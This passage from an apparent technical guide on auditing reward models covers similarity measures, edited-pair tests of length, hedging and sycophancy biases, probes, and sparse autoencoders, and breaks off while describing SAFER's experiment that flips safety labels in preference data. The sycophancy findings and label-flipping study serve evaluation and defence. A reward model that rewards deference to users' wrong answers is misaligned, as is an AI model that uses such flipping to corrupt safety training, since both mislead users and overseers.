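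Matching layers is an easy test, because layers at different depths do very different things. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, set two harder requirements. A measure should be specific, so that its score stays the same under changes that don't affect a network's behaviour, and sensitive, so that its score moves when behaviour changes. They tested both on BERT, an early transformer language model.

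To test specificity, they compared copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds. Measured by PWCCA, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA separated the layers better, and Procrustes distance distinguished them once they were four or five layers apart.

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer (its directions of variation), starting with the smallest. For each measure, they recorded how much they had to delete before the layer differed from the original by more than the usual difference between two training seeds. CKA passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed the threshold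 at about 85% deleted, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

They then measured how well each score predicted differences in behaviour. In each set of representations, they used the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. They computed the Spearman correlation between the other representations' distance from the reference and how much lower their accuracy was.

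| What varied | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Reading sentiment from the layer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Reading sentiment from the layer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy when word overlap misleads | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
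| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row is the closest to a comparison of reward models. It covers 100 models fine-tuned from one copy of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The test sentences share their words but do not follow from each other, so a model that relies on word overlap, a spurious cue, gets them wrong. Accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60% depending on the seed. The similarity scores partly tracked these differences in accuracy, even though Ding and colleagues computed the scores on ordinary sentences.

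The correlations nearly disappeared when the pretraining seed also varied. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in those tests, or that the two sources of variation are hard to account for together. Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the three measures on the language tests, but none of them reliably separated seed changes that affect behaviour from those that don't. The correlations are also with overall accuracy, so they don't show whether a score can identify the inputs on which two models disagree.

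### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can also get a high similarity score because some of their inputs closely resemble each other. Two nearly identical images will produce similar activations in almost any network, including an untrained one. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this on the first layer of an image classifier. CKA was 0.99 between two networks they had scrambled with random noise, but only 0.95 between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

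Their correction, deconfounded CKA, begins with a matrix K₀ of similarities between the inputs themselves. It subtracts from K the multiple of K₀ that fits it best:

K′ = K − aK₀, with a chosen by least squares

It does the same for L, removes any negative eigenvalues so that the results are valid similarity matrices, and computes CKA from them. In the example, the scrambled pair fell to 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair to 0.72, which restored the expected order. The correction helped less in relating CKA to behaviour. Among 50 image classifiers with different seeds, it raised CKA's average correlation with accuracy on corrupted images only from 0.139 to 0.145.

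A small sample can also inflate CKA. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites research showing that CKA approaches its maximum with few examples and many neurons. If X and Y each have n rows (responses) and p columns (neurons) of independent random numbers, the expected CKA is roughly p/(p + n). That is 0.95 for 200 responses and 4,096 neurons, and still 0.29 for 10,000 responses. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the bias is smaller, but it is hard to guess. Engineers can estimate it by shuffling the rows of Y, which destroys any real correspondence with X, and recomputing CKA.

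### Scoring one response at a time

A single score for a whole dataset can hide a minority of inputs that the networks represent very differently. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, introduced a score for individual inputs called PNKA (pointwise normalised kernel alignment). It uses the same matrices K and L as CKA but compares them one row at a time:

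PNKA(i) = Kᵢ·Lᵢ / (‖Kᵢ‖ ‖Lᵢ‖)

Row Kᵢ lists how similar input i is to every other input in the first network. PNKA is high when input i has the same near and distant neighbours in both networks.

Kolling and colleagues applied PNKA to pairs of image classifiers that differed only in initialisation. For one architecture, CKA and the average PNKA were both 0.925, but about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. Low-scoring images were more likely to get wrong labels, and to get different labels from different networks. The pattern held for three architectures and two datasets. When they blurred, warped or adversarially altered a tenth of the images, those images also tended to score lower.

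If reward models behave the same way, PNKA should be lower for the unusual text that a policy produces late in training, where Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagree more. But the link between representation and output may be weaker in reward models than in image classifiers. In the last hidden layer of the image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues studied, two networks shared only about ten dimensions, one for each class, so most of what they had in common there probably concerned the label. A reward model's score depends on one direction among thousands, so a response can have a low PNKA because of differences that don't affect its score.

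### Equal activations, opposite preferences

The reverse problem, that reward models can disagree even when their representations match perfectly, is more serious. Suppose two reward models have identical activations, h = (quality, length), with length measured in hundreds of words. CKA and every PNKA score are then exactly 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0. The first model's score head is (1, 0) and the second's is (1, 1). Response A is one point worse than response B and two hundred words longer, so subtracting B's activations from A's gives (−1, +2). The first model therefore scores A one point below B, while the second scores A one point above B.

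| Reward model | Score head | Margin of A over B | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | −1 | B |
| Second | (1, 1) | −1 + 2 = +1 | A |

The models prefer different responses, but no comparison of their final activations can reveal this, because they differ only in their score heads. The ten score heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained on one frozen network are a real example. Any two of the resulting models have a CKA of 1 on their final activations, yet their margins differed.

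Two models can also agree on every response while their CKA is close to zero. Suppose both models score only quality, which has variance 1, but each also has a direction with variance 100 that its score head ignores. If the two directions are unrelated, CKA is 0.0001. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that linear CKA can approach zero for networks that compute the same function.

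Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much networks can vary in this way. In two-layer linear networks, where they could describe every optimal solution exactly, most solutions allow almost arbitrary hidden activations. They then trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits and adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels on the training images did not change.

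Ordinary training is unlikely to produce contrived hidden representations. Braun and colleagues found that in the linear networks most robust to noise in their weights, the task determines the hidden activations up to rotation, and gradient descent may favour such solutions. However, Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometry questions about cities and found that CKA varied substantially between seeds for networks trained on a single task. Networks trained on two or three tasks were more alike, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in most of the layers studied.

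*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) concludes that similar representations are sufficient, though not necessary, for similar function. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, functional similarity became almost certain as representational similarity approached its maximum. This doesn't contradict the example of equal activations, because the paper tests function by stitching. Stitching fits a simple map from one network's activations into the other's and checks whether the second network's remaining layers still classify accurately. It therefore measures what the activations could support, regardless of what the first network's own output layer does with them. In the example, stitching would work perfectly, and giving both reward models the same score head would end their disagreement.

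That suggests a way to divide up a disagreement. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the activations of two responses in each model, and divide each w by its model's score spread s. Then the difference between the margins is

w₁·d₁ − w₂·d₂ = (w₁ − w₂)·d₁ + w₂·(d₁ − d₂)

The term with w₁ − w₂ comes from the score heads, and the term with d₁ − d₂ comes from the activations. In the example, the heads contribute −2 and the activations contribute nothing. The split makes sense only if the two models' axes correspond, which is most plausible when they share a base model. Even then, if the score heads started from different random values, each network may have learned to push its activations along its own w. The two terms can then be large and cancel out. Swapping the models' roles gives an equally valid split, and if the two splits differ a lot, neither is reliable.

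### Using the scores on reward models

No published study appears to have applied CKA, CCA, Procrustes distance or PNKA to reward models that differ only in their seed. The closest evidence comes from classifiers, such as the BERT models that Ding and colleagues tested. The T5 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained would suit such a study because their seeds vary in a controlled way. For now, engineers have to adapt the methods themselves. Four changes should make the results more informative.

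Activations vary a lot with the subject of the prompt, so a high CKA on raw activations may only mean that both models distinguish cooking questions from coding questions. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, subtracting one response's activation from the other's removes anything the prompt contributes equally to both. The rows of X and Y then hold these differences, one per pair. Skipping the centring step is best here, so that the result doesn't depend on which response in a pair comes first.

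**Weighting by the score head.** *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two networks agree, averaged over all possible targets. A reward model has only one readout, so most of that average is irrelevant to it. The paper also gives a version for a single fixed target. Using the actual score heads as the readouts would leave only the margins, which restates the disagreement. A compromise is to multiply each entry of a pair's activation difference by the matching entry of w, so that each row adds up to the margin, and then compute CKA. In the example of equal activations, with quality and length uncorrelated and equally variable, this lowers CKA from 1 to 0.71. The result depends on the choice of axes, and features from a learned dictionary may be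 better axes than neurons.

**Similarity scores need baselines.** *PRISM* (2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning and found a CKA above 0.998 at every layer, for three models and three kinds of text. Each comparison used only 200 prompts, which may have inflated the scores. Two reward models built on one base model could easily score as high without having learned the same thing from the preference data, so engineers should also compare each reward model with the untouched base model. If all three scores are about 0.99, the similarity is probably inherited. Engineers could also use the base model's similarity matrix as K₀ in deconfounded CKA to focus on what fine-tuning changed, though this may remove inherited structure that the score heads use. Repeating a training run with the same seed shows how much the results vary because of small differences in how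 the hardware does arithmetic. A difference between seeds means little unless it is larger than that variation.

Engineers should compute similarity scores separately for pairs that the models rank the same way and pairs that they rank differently by a clear margin. The two groups should be the same size, since CKA depends on the number of examples. If similarity is lower for the disagreements, as Kolling and colleagues found with images, the models probably represent those responses differently. If similarity is the same for both groups, the cause of the disagreements may be in the score heads or in directions with too little variance to affect the similarity score.

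It also helps to check that the chosen measure can detect a cue at all. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) included such a check in *ReSi*, their benchmark of 24 similarity measures. They planted shortcuts in the training data that gave away the right label for a varying share of examples, then tested whether each measure rated models trained with the same share as more alike than models trained with different shares. Engineers could do the same with reward models by making the longer response the preferred one in 50%, 70% or 90% of training pairs. A measure that can't distinguish the resulting models is unlikely to detect a length cue that wasn't added deliberately.

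## Testing reward models for length, style and sycophancy

A similarity score can show that two reward models represent responses differently, but not which property is behind the difference. To find that property, engineers have to propose cues and test each model for them. Length, style and sycophancy are the obvious ones to start with. Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) warn that reward models can unintentionally pick up sycophancy and superficial stylistic preferences from large, noisy datasets.

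Edited-pair tests and probes complement each other. An edited-pair test changes one cue in a response, such as length, without changing whether the answer is correct, and records how the score changes. A probe tests whether the cue can be decoded from the model's final activation, and an engineer can then measure how closely the cue's direction aligns with the score head.

### Editing one cue at a time

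Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* that comparing the average scores of responses with and without a cue in a labelled dataset can mislead. If the negative responses contain more typos than the positive ones, a reward model that ignores sentiment but penalises typos will seem to reward positivity. Comparing scores by length can mislead in the same way, because longer answers are often more complete.

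An edited pair avoids this by starting from one response and changing only the cue. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the offset C(x) cancels, and the average difference in score estimates the cue's effect on that model.

In practice a language model usually does the editing, and it tends to change other things too. Suppose it adds hedging to a response and also corrects the spelling, and that the reward model gives one point for correct spelling and nothing for hedging. The edited version then scores a point more than the original, so hedging seems to be worth a point. Reber and colleagues fix this by rewriting twice. They ask the language model to reverse its own edit, then compare the two rewritten versions:

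effect = average of [r(rewrite with the cue) − r(rewrite without the cue)]

Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the estimated effect in the example is correctly zero. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct average if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the cue. The first condition is hard to meet for length. A language model often adds facts when it lengthens an answer and may delete them when it shortens the answer again, so the estimate can mix the effect of length with the effect of information.

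A reward model's preference for a cue is a fault only if people don't share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to create pairs of responses testing five cues: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue. The reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, which both the reward models and people favoured. In the training data, when only one of two responses contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time.

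Counting how often an edit reverses a preference misses shifts too small to change the order. *Reward Auditor* (2025) therefore measures how an edit moves the whole distribution of a model's confidence, and reports the size and statistical significance of the shift. Nadaf found that a Skywork reward model penalised formatting and ArmoRM rewarded it, but the test used only two pairs. Nadaf warns that effect sizes from so few pairs are unstable and recommends much larger sets.

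### Finding a cue in the activations

A probe is a simple classifier or direction that an engineer fits to a network's activations to test whether a property can be read from them. The difference-of-means probe is one of the simplest. Run examples with the cue and examples without it through the reward model, average the final activations of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

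p = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

Here h̄₊ is the average activation with the cue and h̄₋ the average without it. The cosine between this direction and the score head's weight vector w is

cos(p, w) = w·p / ‖w‖

A cosine of 1 means the cue moves the activation straight along w, and a cosine of 0 means it moves the activation at right angles to w, which leaves the score unchanged. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so even 0.3 is far above chance.

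The two tests are closely related. Because the score head is linear,

w·(h̄₊ − h̄₋) = average score with the cue − average score without it

If both tests use the same pairs, they will therefore give the same answer about whether the cue raises the average score. The cosine also indicates how much of the cue's effect on the activation reaches the score.

A cue can be easy to read from the activations and still have little influence on the score. If h = (quality, length) and w = (1, 0), a probe can recover length perfectly, but length contributes nothing to the score. Reward models probably represent many properties that barely affect their scores. Their base models learned to represent many properties of text in order to predict it, and preference training puts little pressure on the network to remove the ones that aren't used in the score.

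In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the final activations of five reward models to tell verbose correct answers from concise ones. The AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random verbose answer above a random concise one, was at least 0.996 for four recent models and only 0.84 for an older model based on DeBERTa, an earlier type of language model. Yet length changed the older model's preferences the most, so how well a classifier detects a cue is a poor guide to how much the reward model uses it.

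### Comparing a cue's effect across models

The directions of length probes fitted to two different reward models can't be compared directly. One model's final activation may have 1,024 entries and the other's 4,096, and even when the sizes match, the axes are arbitrary, as the previous section explained.

The cosine between a feature direction and the model's own score head is not safe to compare across models either, because it depends on the scale at which each model stores the feature. If a reward model has hidden state h = (quality, length) and score head w = (1, 1), its length direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the head. A second model stores length at ten times the scale and gives it a tenth of the weight, so h = (quality, 10 × length) and w = (1, 0.1). It gives every response the same score as the first model, but its cosine is 0.10.

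The effect on the score survives these changes of axes. Dividing it by the model's score spread s, measured within prompts on a common set of responses, puts the models on one scale:

e = (average score with the cue − average score without it) / s

The difference between two models' values of e shows how much the cue separates their normalised scores, on average, across the edited pairs.

Nadaf's results show why standardising matters. Nadaf added a direction for agreement to the activations of two reward models. Each unit added changed the score by 1.002 points in the Skywork model and 0.0034 in ArmoRM, so the effect was nearly 300 times as large in Skywork. But the average score gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair was also larger in Skywork, at 6.4 points compared with 0.08 in ArmoRM. Relative to those gaps, the effect was only about four times as large in Skywork. Even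 this comparison is rough, because one unit along a direction may be a large step in one network and a small step in another. Editing the text avoids that problem, since both models receive the same text.

### Length, hedging and agreement in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models. Three come from Skywork's second-generation series and are built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) trained the fourth, which also uses Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is the DeBERTa model, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023.

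To test the effect of length, the researchers built triplets of solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with answers a program can check. They generated 100 solutions to each problem with Llama 3.1 8B and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length without changing the answer, averaging 477 words. A reward model that tracks correctness should score the correct solution higher than the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose.

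The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer to a multiple-choice question and measured how often the hedged correct answer still beat a direct wrong one. The agreement test added to the prompt a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. It used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats wrong | Verbose correct beats wrong | Accuracy lost through hedging (points) | Agrees with user's wrong answer | Agrees with user's right answer |
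|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |

Making the correct solution verbose raised DeBERTa's accuracy but lowered that of the four newer models. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, so its 84% on verbose solutions reflects a preference for long text, not an ability to check arithmetic. The newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but it shouldn't make a wrong solution beat a correct one. Part of the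 penalty may also be justified because the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the padding may have introduced clumsy or mistaken explanations. A second rewrite in the style of Reber and colleagues would help to rule this out.

The length result also depends heavily on the method. On RewardBench 2, all five models' scores correlated positively with length, from 0.27 for the Llama-based Skywork model to 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations don't establish that the models reward length, because they pool responses to different prompts and so include prompt-level offsets, and because better responses may be longer. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 candidate solutions to each GSM8K problem, the within-problem correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the four newer models. Although the newer models' scores barely vary with length in these ordinary solutions, the same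 models penalise deliberate padding.

Hedging a correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The models also penalised hedging in wrong answers, where a warning about uncertainty would be useful. On the mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. When results were averaged for each model and benchmark, the only exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong options), where it preferred the hedged version 63% of the time. Because all five models penalise hedged correct answers, comparing their rankings would understate this bias.

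The reward models agreed with a user's wrong answer between about 24% and 63% of the time. DeBERTa had answered all of these questions correctly before the user gave an opinion, yet when the user suggested the right answer, it chose that answer only 60% of the time (last column of the table). Any added opinion seems to change its choices, so its 63% agreement with wrong answers is not all deference. The AllenAI model almost always accepted a right suggestion and accepted a wrong one 58% of the time, which looks much more like real deference. Its rate of accepting wrong suggestions also varied by subject, from 27% on PlausibleQA to 76% on mathematics. A control prompt in which the user adds an irrelevant sentence would help to separate deference from general instability.

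Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a different form of sycophancy, in which the response praises or endorses the user's view. They found that reward models favoured it about as often as people did. Deferring to a factual error and using a flattering tone are separate cues and need separate tests.

### Writing style

Fein and colleagues also checked whether reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing. For each response they computed s_m, the log-probability that language model m assigns to the text, divided by its length in bytes. Common phrases are likely under every model, so they subtracted the median for the other language models in a panel of ten:

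Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other nine models

A high Δs_m means the text is unusually typical of model m. The study correlated Δs_m with each reward model's scores for 4,800 responses from 24 language models.

The correlations were weak on average, at 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value for every reward model, but they reached about 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For text typical of Llama 2 7B, the correlation was −0.21 for the Llama-based Skywork model and +0.16 for DeBERTa. Style could therefore contribute both to errors that reward models share and to disagreements between them.

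A bias towards a reward model's own base model does not explain the pattern well. The smallest Skywork model, which is built on Qwen3 0.6B, had the strongest correlation with text typical of Qwen2.5 7B but a slightly negative correlation (−0.05) with text typical of its own base.

These figures are weaker evidence than the edited pairs. Nobody changed the style of a response while keeping its content fixed, so Qwen2.5 7B may assign high probability to good answers. The analysis also pools raw scores across prompts. A better test would be to rewrite the same answer in the style of several language models, then subtract scores within each prompt.

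### What the five models can isolate

The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, so comparisons among them are more controlled than most comparisons of public reward models. The larger Qwen-based model is about the same size as the Llama-based 8B model, but its loss from verbosity is higher (13.9 points versus 7.5) and its agreement with wrong answers is lower (24% versus 31%). The smaller Qwen-based model has nearly the same loss from verbosity as the larger one, but its agreement with wrong answers is 43%.

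The AllenAI and Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B share a base family but differ in training. Their loss from verbosity differs by more than 17 points, and their agreement with wrong answers by more than 27. On these two cues, changing the training made a larger difference than changing the base model did. This fits the idea that data curation largely determines how a reward model treats length.

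However, each model comes from a single training run. Fein and colleagues' confidence intervals cover variation across questions but not across seeds, and changing the seed alone can change which response best-of-n selects on a large share of prompts, so a six-point gap between two Skywork models could be partly luck. The comparison also can't identify which difference between the base models matters, or separate the effects of the parts of Skywork's pipeline, since all three models went through all of it.

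### Do ArmoRM's labelled heads match their names?

ArmoRM gives each response 19 scores with names such as honesty, verbosity and code readability, but these names describe the ratings used to fit the scores and may not identify which property raised a response's total. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze an existing reward model and fitted a linear regression from its final activation to each set of ratings, so each scoring head is a probe. They fitted the honesty head to GPT-4's ratings of honesty and the safety head to yes-or-no labels on about 30,000 examples. If GPT-4 tended to rate careful-sounding answers as honest, the honesty head would learn to reward answers for sounding careful.

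The heads also overlap. Wang and colleagues found that most of them correlated strongly with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score. They chose each multiple to remove the correlation on one reference dataset, but it could return on other data.

ArmoRM's network for combining the heads can weight them in surprising ways. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, gives an example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and the head for code complexity gets the largest weight. Either that head measures something broader than its name suggests, or the network uses it for another purpose.

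Testing whether a head measures the property it is named for requires pairs of responses that people rate differently on that property and similarly on everything else. An informal independent audit used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The auditor chose pairs that differed by at least two points on one rating and by at most one point on each of the others. The verbosity head scored the more verbose response higher in 95% of 200 pairs, and the helpfulness head scored the more helpful response higher in 67%. On 800 ordinary preference pairs, the verbosity head had scored the preferred response higher only 39% of the time. A head can measure verbosity accurately and still get a low result on ordinary preference pairs, because raters don't have to prefer verbose responses.

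The audit does not settle what the safety and honesty heads measure. Its labels include "engagement", "relevance" and "harmlessness", none of which is among the 19 objectives that Wang and colleagues list, so some of its results may come from heads other than the ones named. The verbosity head did well, but on a dataset closely related to the one used to train it. A stronger test of the honesty head would replace a true statement with an equally fluent false one of the same length. The honesty score should then fall, and by more than the scores for style or complexity.

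### How probes go wrong

A probe picks up everything that differs between its two groups of examples. Nadaf's results for the Skywork model seem to show this. The direction for confidence had a cosine of 0.26 with the score head, and the direction for hedging had 0.25. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so at least one of these would normally be negative. The two sets of examples probably shared some other difference, such as fluency, that the model rewards. The direction for agreement had the highest cosine, 0.34, although the same model strongly penalised sycophancy in Nadaf's edited pairs. There were only two such pairs, so neither result is conclusive, but a conflict like this is a good reason to recheck the probe's examples.

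Nadaf also measured how the score changes when a direction is added to the activations, but these measurements aren't an independent check. If the score head is linear, adding a direction of length 1 to the final activation must change the score by ‖w‖ times the cosine between that direction and the head's weight vector w. In the Skywork model, the ratio of the measured slope to the cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts, so the slopes are nearly proportional to the cosines. This confirms that the score head is linear, but not that the "agreement" direction represents agreement.

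Narrow examples are also a problem, because a length direction from mathematics solutions may mostly represent extra steps of working, which have no equivalent in a letter or a recipe. For general requests, Fein and colleagues built a new length probe from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. They sampled 64 responses to each of 293 prompts and contrasted the two longest with the two shortest. This covers more kinds of writing but doesn't control for quality, so the longest responses may also be the most complete. Edited examples have fewer confounds but less variety than natural ones, so it is worth fitting a probe to each and checking whether they give similar effects on held-out pairs.

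Some cues also occupy more than one direction. To test for this, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier, deleted the direction it used from the activations, and trained another. In the AllenAI model, the AUC for length fell from 0.996 to 0.51, so a single direction held nearly all the information about length that a classifier could use. In the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 1.00 to 0.77. Deleting one direction to remove length from that model's score could therefore leave part of the cue behind.

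A cue's effect may also vary between prompts. Suppose extra length raises the score by one point on requests for an explanation and lowers it by one point on requests for a quick fact. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the average effect is zero and so is the cosine. Engineers should therefore look at the spread of effects across pairs and compute e separately for different kinds of prompt.

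Sycophancy is the hardest of these cues to isolate with a probe. Fein and colleagues tried to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one in the final activations, and the AUC ranged from 0.49 (about chance) to 0.77. A probe for agreement therefore finds a direction that largely combines both kinds. When Fein and colleagues removed such a direction, they could not reduce harmful agreement without losing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

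## Breaking reward model activations into sparse features

Edited pairs and probes can only test cues that an engineer has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features from a reward model's activations without needing a list of cues, and people work out afterwards what each feature responds to. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the activation has dimensions, but only a small fraction are active on any one piece of text. If the active features correspond to recognisable properties, an engineer can list the ones that raised a response's score, including some that nobody suspected.

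### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE processes each activation h in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per feature: W_enc·h + b_enc.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to zero. The ones that remain are the feature activations fᵢ, which are never negative.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset. This gives the reconstruction ĥ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b_dec.

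Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offset to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The directions normally have length 1, so fᵢ measures how far feature i moves the activation.

An SAE has more feature directions than h has dimensions. If it could use all of them at once, it could rebuild h in infinitely many ways, and its features would not need to mean anything. Sparsity rules out most of these ways, on the assumption that any one text has only a few of the many properties a network can represent. The oldest sparsity rule, ReLU with an L1 penalty, sets negative values to zero and adds a term to the loss proportional to the sum of the feature activations. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

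### Dividing a score among features

Suppose an engineer trains an SAE on the final activation, the vector that the score head multiplies by w. Write e = h − ĥ for the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Substituting h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b_dec + e into r = w·h + b gives

r = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + (w·b_dec + b) + w·e

The middle term is the same for every response. Dropping the error term leaves

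r ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + constant

Each feature contributes its activation times w·dᵢ to the reward. Nadaf calls w·dᵢ the feature's reward alignment. It depends only on the weights of the reward model and the SAE, so an engineer can compute it for every feature in the dictionary without running any text through the model.

Here is an example with three features and a constant of 0.5:

| Feature | w·d | Activation in A | Activation in B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | B minus A |
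|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| Bulleted list | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 | +1.6 |
| Apology | −0.6 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Constant | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score | | | | 2.6 | 3.9 | +1.3 |

Response B scores 1.3 points higher than A, and its list contributes 1.6 points to that difference. A second reward model with the same features but an alignment of zero for lists would prefer A by 0.3, so the two models would disagree only because they weight lists differently.

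The sum is exact only for the reconstruction. If the reward model gives B a score of 3.7, the error term is −0.2, and no feature accounts for it. SAEs are usually judged by the share of variance they explain, but a high share does not rule out large errors in the score, because it covers all directions and the score depends on only one. Delisle and Tan (2026) describe an extreme case in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In a middle layer of the language model Qwen2.5 7B, a single direction held 99.9% of the variance, so their SAEs could explain 99.96% of the total while missing 33% of the variance in all the other directions. For a reward model, a better check is how closely w·ĥ + b reproduces the score gaps between responses.

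The formula also fails at earlier layers, where a feature's contribution along w is a poor guide to its effect on the score. Nadaf found that the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 on three preference pairs in a Skywork reward model. To measure the effect of a middle-layer feature, an engineer has to remove it, run the remaining layers and see how the score changes. Many networks also rescale the activation just before the score head, so even a final-layer SAE should take the rescaled vector as its input.

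Nadaf's software library can compute the decomposition, but Nadaf had not yet applied it to a reward model when the paper came out in April 2026. It is still unclear whether a few features account for most of the variation in scores. If thousands of features each contribute a little, listing them will not explain much.

### Safety features and altered training data

Early work applied SAEs to language models that had already been through RLHF. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained two dictionaries, one twice as large as the other, on each of the five layers that RLHF had changed most. They had GPT-4 describe only the features most similar in both, reasoning that a feature found at two dictionary sizes is more likely to be real.

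Later studies examined the internals of reward models themselves. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. For each model, they trained a TopK SAE on activations from three quarters of the way through the network. The SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They trained it first on 100 million tokens of general web text, then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data, where they expected the activation to reflect the wider context.

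To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the chosen responses (Hᵢ⁺) and over all the rejected ones (Hᵢ⁻), then computed

sᵢ = (Hᵢ⁺ − Hᵢ⁻) / (Hᵢ⁺ + Hᵢ⁻ + C)

C is the average of Hᵢ⁺ + Hᵢ⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 features rated 5. On a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

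Response length can mislead anyone using this ranking to look for cues, because the totals grow with the amount of text. A feature that is equally active in every sentence gets a positive score if the chosen responses are longer. The descriptions can mislead too. The top-ranked feature scored +0.59, meaning it was more active in chosen responses, yet GPT-4o described it as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The feature may respond to the topic of harm, which a refusal can also mention.

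Shi and colleagues then tested the features by altering the training data. They scored each preference pair by how much more strongly the safe features fired, relative to the unsafe ones, in the chosen response than in the rejected one, per token. They swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the result. The original 1-billion-parameter model scored 92.3 for safety and 89.4 for chat on RewardBench. After the swaps, the new models scored as follows:

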